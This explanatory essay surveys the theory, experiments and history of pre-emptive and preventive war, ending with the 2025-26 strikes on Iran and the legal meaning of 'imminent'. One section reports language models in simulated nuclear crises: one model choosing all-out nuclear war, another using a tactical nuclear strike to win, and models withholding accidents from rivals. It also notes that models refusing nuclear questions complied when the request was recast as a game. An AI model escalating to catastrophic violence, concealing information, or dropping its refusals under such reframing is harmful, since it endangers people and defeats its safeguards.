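
Chat reduced war more than binding promises did, though in theory it should have had no effect. Many pairs seem to have settled on an equal split, either ten tokens at once or five in each stage. The second arrangement relied on the rising player keeping a promise it was free to break. Declining players refused 66 per cent of opening offers of five tokens without chat, but only 31 per cent with it.

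So a promise that perfectly selfish players would ignore can work between real people. But as in the earlier experiments, the stakes were small, and a player who trusted the wrong partner started afresh in the next round. The result for expensive wars seems more reliable. When fighting cost nine tokens, war almost disappeared in the later rounds, and only 8 per cent of offers of ten tokens led to a fight.

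### When the threat is uncertain

The students knew exactly how much power would shift and when, but a government usually has to guess whether its rival is building a weapon at all. Debs and Monteiro (2014) pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace prevails. But a state that can hide the investment may hope to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may strike without conclusive evidence.

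Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger state loses 20 points if it strikes and 50 if the weaker state finishes a weapon. A strike is certain to stop any weapons programme, so the stronger state should strike if it thinks a programme is more than 40 per cent likely. The weaker state would always build the weapon if the stronger state never struck, but it wouldn't build if the stronger state always struck, and the strikes would then have no target.

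In equilibrium, therefore, both sides must be unpredictable. The weaker state builds 40 per cent of the time, which leaves the stronger one indifferent between striking and waiting, and 60 per cent of strikes hit a country with no programme. If striking reduced the stronger state's payoff by only 5, the weaker state would build just 10 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of strikes would be mistakes. Lowering this loss deters more programmes but makes a larger share of strikes mistaken. Inspections that both sides trust would remove the reason for these attacks.

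Preventive strikes may also look better in the models than they are in practice, because a war in the models settles the dispute permanently. A real strike may destroy buildings but leave the rival with its engineers and plans. Suppose a rival is 40 per cent likely to build a weapon that would cause the stronger state a loss of 10 a year over the next 20 years, for an average loss of 80. A strike that delays the weapon by three years reduces that to 68. If the strike itself causes a loss of 5, the total is 73, which is only slightly better than not striking.

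But the strike may convince the rival that it needs the weapon. In this example, even if the chance that the rival eventually builds it rises only from 40 to 45 per cent, the total loss is about 82, and the stronger state would have done better to wait. If the chance rises to 90 per cent, the loss is 158. A government considering a strike therefore needs to know how the rival will react, which is harder to judge than whether the bombs will hit. The case for striking is strongest when the rival is already determined to build the weapon and would need many years to recover.

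Instead of attacking or waiting, a declining state can also choose limited containment, which means restraining the rising state by means short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models this option. Containment reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by acting friendly until it is strong, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In the model, the declining state forgoes preventive war because of this evidence, even when the shift in power is large. However, containment causes some needless competition between states whose goals are compatible, and it does not prevent war in this way when the declining state already knows that its rival's goals conflict with its own.

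## Experiments in which players strike with nothing to gain

In the preventive-war experiment by Abbink and colleagues, declining players earned more on average by attacking at once. In other experiments, an attack costs the attacker money and wins no prize, so anyone who attacks is probably either afraid of the other player or happy to do harm.

### A button that costs money to press

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired players who knew nothing about each other. Each player had 1,500 yen (between $10 and $15) and a red button on a computer screen. If neither pressed the button within the time limit, both kept all their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer strike back.

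The table shows how much a player ends up with. It assumes that if both press, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Other player waits | Other player presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 1,500 | 500 |
| **Player presses** | 1,400 | 950 on average |

The game is a stag hunt. Pressing costs a player 100 yen if the other player would have waited, but saves 450 yen on average if the other player presses too. About half the players pressed, nearly all of them within the first second.

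Spite could also explain this, since a successful attacker finishes 900 yen ahead of the victim. To separate spite from self-defence, Simunovic and colleagues ran a version in which only one player in each pair could press. That player had nothing to fear but could do the same harm at the same price, and only 1 of 26 attacked. With so few people, the true share could be as high as 20 per cent, which is still far below half. Most attackers in the original game were therefore probably defending themselves, usually against someone who only wanted to keep the money.

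Simunovic wrote in her thesis on these experiments, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, that players could not reasonably expect the other person to want to attack. But they had good reason to expect that the other person might attack anyway. By Schelling's rule, a player who cares only about money should press if the other is more than about 18 per cent likely to press. Half the players pressed, so pressing earned 1,175 yen on average, compared with 1,000 for waiting.

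If only spiteful players had pressed, at a rate of 1 in 26, waiting would have been the better choice. Attacking was better because so many others pressed out of fear. The experiment doesn't show whether players understood this or overestimated how spiteful strangers are.

### How often people press

Two later experiments kept the same rules and the 100 yen cost of pressing, but gave players less money and made the victim's loss smaller. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, gave each player 500 yen and set the victim's loss at 400. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, gave 176 Japanese students 1,000 yen each and set the loss at 500.

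| Experiment | Share of a victim's money lost | Chance of attack above which pressing pays | Players who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | 67% | 18% | 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second study | 67% | 18% | 30% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 80% | 40% | about 40% |
| Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi | 50% | 33% | 19% |

The 2017 paper suggests that fewer students attacked because they had less to lose. This is plausible, but the table only weakly supports it, because attack rates in the two 2013 studies differ by 20 percentage points even though the payoffs were the same. The 2016 players needed the strongest expectation of attack to justify pressing, yet they pressed about twice as often as the 2017 players. They may have thought less about the odds than about losing four-fifths of their money. An experiment that varied only the victim's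 loss would give a clearer answer.

In the 2017 experiment, fear led people to press the button when waiting would have earned them more. With 19 per cent of players pressing, the average payoff was about 904 yen for waiting and about 861 yen for pressing.

In questions afterwards, the same players rated their worry that the other person would press faster. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.5 among those who had pressed and 3.7 among those who had waited. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would have been happier if both had held back, 12 were indifferent, and 5 preferred a successful attack. People may invent respectable motives after the fact, but these answers are consistent with the evidence from the one-button experiment that few players attack out of spite.

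We can infer little about governments from these rates. Multiplying every sum by a million would leave the 18 per cent limit unchanged for a player who cared only about money. But a real attack kills people, while an attacker in the laboratory only takes a small sum from a student. Leaders may therefore be much slower to strike, though they also have far more to lose by waiting too long, which could make them quicker. The comparison between the two-button and one-button versions is more useful than either rate alone, because the stakes were the same in both and only the threat changed.

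Wording may matter too, because the 2017 instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". Some players may have thought of the button as a way to protect their money and hardly considered that it hurt someone, which a leader ordering a missile strike could not overlook.

### Groups and outsiders

States make decisions in groups, and psychologists have often found groups more competitive than individuals. Mifune and colleagues therefore had 399 students play either alone or in groups of three. Each individual or group faced either an individual or a group, with 50 individuals or groups in each of the four conditions. Groups had five minutes to talk before the game. The experimenters expected people to attack more often when they faced a group, because groups seem more threatening.

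Groups facing a single person attacked most often. Individuals facing individuals attacked about 40 per cent of the time, and groups facing groups attacked at a similar rate. Mifune and colleagues described the rate for groups facing one person as roughly double those rates. Their test statistics imply that 36 of these 50 groups attacked, compared with 17 of the 50 people facing them.

On those figures, both sides misjudged the danger. A group needed to expect an attack more than 40 per cent of the time to justify pressing, but its opponents attacked only 34 per cent of the time. The individuals faced an attack 72 per cent of the time and should have pressed, but two-thirds of them didn't.

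Mifune and colleagues offered two explanations. A group had more to lose in total, since a strike cost each of its three members 400 yen. Groups may also have attacked because they overestimated how frightened a lone person would be of them, and so expected that person to strike. The researchers did not ask groups what they expected, so the second explanation remains a guess.

In *Preemptive Strikes or not*, Song (2023) also studied groups and found that a threat from the other side made people feel both fear and hope but did not change how often they struck first. People did tend to strike first in two further experiments, one with punishment and one with leaders, both of which real armies and governments have.

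Belonging to different groups did not increase fear when the groups were trivial. The 2017 experiment grouped students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the attack rate was 19.3 per cent whether or not the partner shared their preference. Nationality may matter more. Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) describe an earlier study by Jing and colleagues in which Japanese players attacked Americans and Chinese more often than fellow Japanese. Players who saw the countries as strong competitors were also more likely to attack.

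### Giving players a way to defend themselves

A player who attacks only out of fear would rather block the rival's attack, if that were possible, than strike first. Jing and colleagues asked attackers after the game whether they would have preferred a purely defensive option, and many said yes. Kashihara and Shimizu then gave 1,153 Japanese adults, averaging about 43 years old, a defensive option from the start.

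Each player began with 500 points. Attacking cost 100 points and took 400 from the other player. Defending also cost 100 points and blocked any attack, while doing nothing was free. There was no race to press first. If both players attacked, both ended with nothing. Because an attack did not stop the other player's attack, players who feared being attacked had a reason to defend but no longer had a reason to attack.

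| Choice | Opponent is Japanese | Opponent is an immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Defend | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| Do nothing | 44.9% | 39.2% |

Most players who acted chose the harmless option, defence. But they spent too much on it, because defence was worth buying only if the other player was more than 25 per cent likely to attack, and Japanese players attacked other Japanese players at only about half that rate.

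The researchers had predicted that people would defend more often against immigrants. People did so slightly more often, but the difference fell just short of the standard of proof they had set in advance. The players also knew nothing about these opponents except the label "immigrant", so the result is little evidence of how people react to a rival they know and distrust.

The 13 per cent who attacked are harder to explain, because attacking gave them no protection. Some may have been spiteful, and others confused or careless, since all 500 points were worth only 100 yen, less than a dollar. Such attacks were more common here than in the one-button game.

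### Strikes across many rounds

In the red-button games, a player who expects an attack has good reason to attack first, because the first press cancels the second. In theory, players have no such reason in two other games, which economists designed to last many rounds.

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over time. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned very little afterwards and could never strike back. The attacker gained no money from doing this. They ran four versions of the experiment to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and up to 80 per cent of players struck. Players were much less hostile where they could build trust.

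Players who care only about money, and know this about each other, should never strike in such a game. In the last round, a strike earns nothing and prevents no later danger, so nobody should strike. Knowing this, players have no reason to strike in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A little doubt is enough to break this chain. Small risks in each round add up, as in Schelling's version with turns, and here an early strike removes all of them.

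### Hidden rockets, head starts and trade

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to this game. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one rocket for AU$1. In any round, either player could pay AU$1.50 to strike.

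A player who struck with more rockets than the other disabled only the other. If both had the same number, a strike disabled both, and a player who struck with fewer disabled only himself. Disabled players lost all their lottery earnings so far and received only a tenth of later ones. The instructions called the rockets "tokens" and never mentioned war.

| Version | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets per player |
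|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Unequal start, rockets visible | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| Unequal start, rockets visible, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

As in the earlier game, theory predicts that players will neither buy rockets nor strike in any version. Most players bought rockets anyway. When a research assistant sorted the explanations that buyers gave in the first two versions, 82 per cent said they wanted to protect themselves, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to disable the other player.

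When players started equal and could see each other's rockets, peace usually depended on neither getting ahead. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket every time they could, and neither ever struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the leaders struck as soon as they were one rocket ahead.

Players may have struck to save money or out of spite, as well as out of fear. A leader who expected the race to continue could spend AU$1.50 on a strike in the second round and save up to AU$11 on rockets. President Eisenhower likewise wondered how long the United States could afford to deter the Soviet Union. The saving depends on the rival's willingness to keep buying rockets, so it still comes from mutual fear, but an attacker could be thinking mainly of the money. Three players struck in the last round, when a strike could neither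 protect them nor save them money, so their strikes look more like spite.

Players struck much less often when the rockets were hidden. In 16 pairs one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these pairs had a strike. The three strikes in this version all came when the players were level, so each strike disabled both players. One of the three attackers admitted pressing the button by mistake. Players who were ahead held back because they couldn't tell whether an attack was safe, which is the simplest argument for secrecy. But players spent about as much on hidden rockets as on visible ones. Real governments also have spies and satellites, and a state that learned it was ahead would be in the same dangerous position as a leading player who could see the other side's rockets.

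Giving one player a head start of half a rocket made strikes more common. Players could only buy whole rockets, so one of them was always ahead. Nine of the players with the head start struck in the first round and eight struck later. In four other pairs, the player with the head start neither struck nor bought a rocket at first, and the rival overtook them and struck.

In this version, seven of the nine pairs without a strike kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket. A leader who is half a rocket ahead can fall behind in one round if the rival buys and he doesn't. With a lead of one and a half rockets, he would still be ahead after the rival's next purchase and could wait to see it before reacting. This fits Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that great inequality can reduce the fear of surprise, but only roughly,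 because players chose their own gaps and more trusting players may have chosen differently from the start.

Trade cut the share of unequal pairs in which a player struck from 70 per cent to 27 per cent. In each round, the players had a minute to agree on how to divide AU$7, and if they failed they kept only their lottery winnings. Nearly all of them agreed to split it equally, which paid more than any lottery. A player who struck lost this extra income for the rest of the game.

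The extra money may not be the only reason trade reduced strikes. In each round, traders also spent a minute adjusting their demands on the screen while watching each other's, and they almost always reached a fair deal. This was a form of communication, which also reduced attacks in Khan's experiment. Giving players the same extra money without bargaining would help to separate the two effects. Abbink and colleagues concluded that trade reduces arms races as well as strikes, but the figures support only the claim about strikes. Unequal players spent slightly more on rockets with trade than without it, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

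### Language models in invented nuclear crises

Researchers have also run crisis games with large language models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. The players led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

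Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

In one of the seven scenarios, which concerned fear of a first strike, each leader was told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. The three models responded differently to this scenario.

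- Gemini took the warning literally. In a game against GPT-5.2, it chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, reasoning that "the window for preemptive action is closing". No other model deliberately chose all-out war in any of the 21 games.
- GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war against Gemini, but by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning, and the game randomly raised this to a full attack.
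- Claude, playing Gemini, began by returning its forces to their positions before the crisis. It pointed out that its briefing elsewhere described the intelligence as moderately reliable with significant gaps. Gemini backed off, and Claude then escalated gradually and won.

This is poor evidence that a rival's destructive option is enough to make a model attack. Gemini was told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction", so it was following the advice in its instructions. The players also had plenty to gain from aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Claude's caution is more informative, because it went against the advice. But the 12 games with deadlines covered four scenarios, so there were only a few games of each.

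Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2 the most. When the only deadline was a distant limit of 40 turns, it lost all four games against the other models, and its escalation typically peaked at moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight games, and its escalation typically peaked at a threat to destroy the enemy's cities. Claude won all six of its games under the 40-turn limit and two of six under the shorter deadlines.

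In one of these games, GPT-5.2 was losing a contest over mineral deposits on the last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and used a tactical nuclear weapon, which won it the game. It struck to avoid losing the minerals, not out of fear of attack.

Payne acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Only the deadline games included the threats of annihilation and the overthrow of the government. He also wrote that GPT-5.2 had held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds, when nobody enforced the deadline. This would be a much cleaner comparison, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include the first-strike scenario.

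The accidents provide better evidence about fear and misunderstanding. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would make it more severe, and only that model was told when this happened. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none did, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how an error known to only one side can keep two peaceful sides fighting. In Payne's games, though, the models often tried to look dangerous, which gave them a reason not to disclose accidents.

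His study had no human players to compare with the models. He cited Lamparth and colleagues, who found in 2024 that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was worded. He expected newer models, which might behave differently, to soon replace the ones he tested.

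Presenting a crisis as a game can change what a model does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a 2026 paper on nine language models, reports that several of them, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. All nine took part once the researchers described the decision as a move in an academic game. A launch order in such a game is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would tell an official who asked about a real crisis.

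## How often states have struck first out of fear

In the red-button experiments, between a fifth and a half of the players struck first, mostly out of fear. Governments have done so much less often. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter called a war pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He used the Correlates of War project's list of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He found that only three fitted his definition: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

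Reiter's explanation is that striking first does serious political damage. A government that fires the first shot looks like the aggressor and may lose the allies it needs. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff wanted to bomb Syria first. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused because she expected to need American help, and the Arab armies attacked that afternoon. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) treats this as a case in which the political drawbacks of striking first outweighed a considerable military advantage. It is strong evidence for Reiter's explanation because the usual reason for waiting, that the enemy might not attack, had almost disappeared.

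An article from the Carnegie Council argues that pre-emptive strikes are rare because rivals can seldom tell whether the other side's preparations are aggressive or defensive, so they seldom feel sure enough to attack. If this doubt holds governments back, better intelligence could make pre-emption more common, which wouldn't follow if allies were restraining them. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that such strikes should be rare anyway because, as Fearon also thought, a first-strike advantage rarely rules out every peaceful bargain.

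Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found a much larger number by counting preventive wars as well as pre-emptive ones. He examined 79 wars between 1816 and 1997 and counted those in which a state satisfied with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars, with a range from 19 to 33 per cent. He couldn't separate pre-emption from prevention because the databases don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble. If Reiter's count is roughly right, nearly all of Lindley's cases are preventive.

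Lindley's rule probably includes some wars that satisfied states started for other reasons, such as helping an ally. But he found that satisfied attackers had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas states that wanted to change the status quo had at least twice the power of their victims. Weak states don't usually attack strong ones for plunder, so fear is a plausible motive for many of these wars.

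### July 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilising. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, each day Germany waited used up time the plan depended on. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium three days later. Baliga and Sjöström cite Henry Kissinger's account of a similar fear among the Russian military, who thought war inevitable and worried about losing it "before we had time to unsheath our sword".

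The first-strike advantage was largely imaginary. Van Evera (1984) described a "cult of the offensive" in which Europeans before the First World War came to believe that attackers would win short, decisive wars, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defence much stronger. Until it is tested, a false belief in the advantage creates the same pressure to strike first as a true one.

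Some historians have gone further and argued that the war plans left politicians no choice. A. J. P. Taylor wrote in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway timetables imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Kissinger called the plans a doomsday machine because mobilisation by one country, for any reason, was almost certain to start a general war.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued since 1990 that this gets the politics wrong. Leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg understood that general mobilisation would mean war. The Russians ordered it after deciding that war was probably coming anyway, so they accepted war and had not lost control of their armies. In a 2017 H-Diplo/ISSF forum, he stressed how much the Germans were reacting to Russian moves, and he took Russian and French duplicity as a sign that both governments knew the risks. Holger Herwig, in *The Marne, 1914*, adds that no government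 mentioned an inexorable military timetable, even in passing, when deciding for war.

Trachtenberg has the stronger argument, but his reply weakens Taylor's case much more than Schelling's. A leader who mobilises because he thinks war is coming and wants to fight it on favourable terms behaves exactly like the calm players in the attack game. Why leaders thought war was coming remains in doubt. The historian Fritz Fischer blamed German ambition. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes set out six views, including Konrad Jarausch's that Germany took a calculated risk that went wrong. German generals also worried that Russia would be too strong to fight by about 1917, which gave them a motive for preventive war. Fear of being struck first seems to explain the haste of the last few days before the war better than it explains the war itself.

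### Korea, 1950

American-led forces landed behind the North Korean army in September 1950 and crossed into North Korea in early October. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops kept advancing. Mao Zedong feared that the United States, which had sent its navy to protect Taiwan, would use Korea as a base to attack China. Chinese troops began secretly crossing the Yalu River on 19 October.

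The Chinese had the advantage of surprise and timing. The Americans were advancing through mountains in scattered columns and badly underestimated how many Chinese soldiers were already there. If Mao had waited, he would have faced a dug-in army on his border. The Chinese offensive in late November drove the Americans and their allies out of North Korea.

President Truman had no plan to invade China, so Mao seems to have reacted to what the Americans could do rather than what they wanted to do. But he had other reasons to fight. Stalin had urged him to send troops, and the historian Chen Jian has argued from Chinese documents that Mao wanted a victory over the Americans to raise China's standing and keep its revolution going at home. The attack Mao feared was also months or years away, if it was coming at all. On the usual definition, that makes this case at least as preventive as it is pre-emptive,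 and Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars could reasonably be two.

### Israel, June 1967

RAND calls the Israeli attack of 5 June 1967 the archetype of pre-emption. In the second half of May, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Jordan signed a military pact with Egypt. Israel called up its reserves, which took so many people away from farms and factories that it couldn't keep them mobilised for long.

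Striking first gave Israel a large advantage in the 1967 war. Its aircraft destroyed some 300 Egyptian planes on the first day, most of them on the ground, and whichever side lost its air force had little hope in open desert.

It is much less clear whether Egypt was about to attack. Its army commander had planned an air attack for late May, but President Nasser called it off. Menachem Begin, a minister in Israel's 1967 cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations didn't prove Nasser was going to attack. American intelligence expected Israel to win no matter who struck first. Israeli leaders also wanted to reopen the straits and restore Israel's deterrent power, which they thought Nasser was destroying.

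Another explanation is that the crisis began partly with Egyptian fears that Israel was building a nuclear weapon. Bas and Coe (2011) use the war to illustrate a model in which neither side yet has a new weapon, but one is likely to get it first and both expect a war when it does. Israel was the side close to a bomb, and Egypt had reason to worry about the Israeli reactor at Dimona.

Fear of a coming attack seems to have decided when Israel struck in 1967, which makes that war the best of the three cases. But the fear arose from a blockade and a troop movement in a long-running dispute. Nobody has found a war between two otherwise contented states in which each attacked only because the other was able to attack.

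### What the count leaves out

Three of 67 wars began this way, but that share doesn't measure how often frightened governments strike, because it leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. If there have been 300 crises in which a government expected an attack and thought it would do much better by going first, three strikes would be a rate of 1 per cent. If there have been only ten, the rate is 30 per cent. RAND thinks the combination of a near-certain threat and a large first-strike advantage is extremely rare, which suggests that there have been few such crises and that the rate is therefore higher.

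Fear can also do a lot of damage without starting a war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American nuclear bombers went to their highest alert ever, and dozens stayed in the air around the clock. The Correlates of War list omits such crises, along with arms races and false alarms. Reiter's definition also excludes wars that had other causes, even if fear was what finally led a state to attack.

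Leaders may also avoid pre-emptive war because they understand the danger. President Kennedy had been reading Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, which presented 1914 as an accident of rigid plans. The National Interest's *The Great War* says her interpretation was mistaken but of considerable value in the Cuban crisis. Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strike that several advisers wanted. If a theory of accidental war helps leaders prevent such wars, their rarity will make the theory look weaker than it is.

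The nuclear record in particular is too short to settle much. If there have been five crises as grave as the Cuban missile crisis, and each carried a 10 per cent risk of a pre-emptive strike, the chance of getting through all five without one was still 59 per cent.

The count does refute the idea that armed and suspicious states routinely go to war because each fears the other will strike first. Hundreds of pairs of states have lived with that suspicion for decades. In early 2026, for example, Iran didn't strike first despite repeated threats of attack and what The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* calls the largest American build-up ever in the region. The danger was real, but Iran was still negotiating and could hardly have disarmed the United States by surprise, so it had little to gain by striking first.

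### Attacks on weapons programmes

Governments have been more willing to attack a weapon that a rival is still building. The United States considered this twice and held back both times. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned him. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 report for the Pentagon, concludes that advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing, probably because of a strong moral aversion to starting wars. This moral explanation is hard to separate from a military one, since the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948 and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. According to RAND, leaders readily turn to deterrence when a threat is uncertain and striking first looks only slightly better than waiting, as it did then.

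In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's nuclear programme, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather see a Chinese test than attack without provocation. China exploded its first bomb the following month. It then kept a small arsenal for decades and reconciled with the United States in the 1970s, so an attack would have been a terrible mistake, though nobody in 1964 could have been sure of that.

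Israel attacked twice, first on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was close to completion. Begin, by then prime minister, argued that this was the last chance to bomb the reactor, because doing so once it was running would spread radiation. But Iraq went on to start a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium, and dispersed it so well that RAND cites it as a model of how to survive such attacks. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the Iraqi effort had been drifting before the raid and that the raid turned it into a determined attempt to build a bomb. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

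*Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) found that preventive attacks generally fail to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that deterrence has been highly successful at preventing their use.

The strongest counterexample is Israel's bombing of a building in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later judged that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria, which had built it with North Korean help, didn't retaliate, and no sign has emerged that it tried to build another. Israel kept quiet about the raid for years, which let Syria's president avoid a public humiliation. The programme also seems to have depended on one building and one foreign supplier, whereas Iran had many sites, thousands of trained people and its own industry.

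### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days. Israel said that Iran was close to being able to build a nuclear bomb. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Other American officials said they had delayed it by about two years, while a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated a delay of a few months.

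Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, just after a third round of talks in Geneva. The Indian Express reports that Trump described the aim as "eliminating imminent threats" and that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, spoke of an existential threat. A week earlier Steve Witkoff, the chief American negotiator, had said Iran was probably a week away from having bomb-making material. Independent experts rejected this. Even if he had been right, Iran would still have had to build a weapon and then attack two countries that could answer with nuclear weapons, so the fear these statements describe is preventive.

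The attack started a long war. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and the heaviest fighting died down in April. Qatar and Pakistan brokered a deal in June, but it collapsed within weeks, according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026). In early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed until Washington met seven conditions. Trump said on 4 December that new Israeli strikes "would make sense" once Israel had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. He still defends the war as necessary to prevent an Iranian bomb. Tehran denies developing one, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Awaits Steps from Iran to End the War*.

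The bombing did serious physical damage. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* goes through the steps of making a weapon, and the main ones are below.

| Part of the programme | Damage | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges, which enrich uranium | Probable loss of many of about 18,000 working machines | Nearly 4,000 machines that weren't running; possible undeclared ones |
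| Milling of uranium ore | Probable loss of the only plant | Earlier stocks of milled uranium |
| Conversion to gas for enrichment | Loss of the only plant | A new, secret plant is possible |
| Highly enriched uranium | Largely intact, but mostly buried at Isfahan | Enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment |
| Scientists | An estimated 11 to 20 killed | Many others with the same training |

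The outside world now knows much less about what is left of Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or find 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) adds that the agency has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed shortly before the first attack. Iran says inspections can't resume until the American military threat ends.

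So the strikes have probably delayed any Iranian bomb but made it harder to rule one out. American intelligence agencies say they watch the Isfahan site and would very likely see any attempt to dig up the uranium, though Iran may have moved some of it before the bombing. Nobody outside Iran can say how long the delay is, or whether its leaders now want a weapon more than they did before. The first strikes also led to the loss of inspections, which were the best means of checking on the programme. That matters for any decision to strike again, because in Debs and Monteiro's model a government that can't see whether a programme exists may attack on suspicion.

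### The *Caroline* and the meaning of "imminent"

The legal test for striking first comes from a dispute over an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were using it to carry supplies across the Niagara River. A British force crossed to the American side at night, killed a man, set the boat on fire and let it drift towards the falls. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than that need required.

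The UN Charter of 1945 complicates this, because Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, cited by Middle East Eye, sets out three readings. The strictest allows force only after an attack, and a looser one allows it when an attack is imminent. The loosest allows force against threats that may develop later, which Milanovic considers unlawful. The United States holds that states may act against an imminent attack. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), a defence of the strikes, quotes an American air force manual for this position. The Law Gazette notes that the International Court of Justice has never formally ruled on the matter.

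"Imminent" can mean that an attack is about to happen, or that the enemy has the intention and ability to attack and this is the last chance to stop it, whenever the attack would come. The second meaning fits Begin's case for bombing Osirak, though the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that raid. The second meaning also covers many preventive attacks, so evidence of the enemy's intention is especially important.

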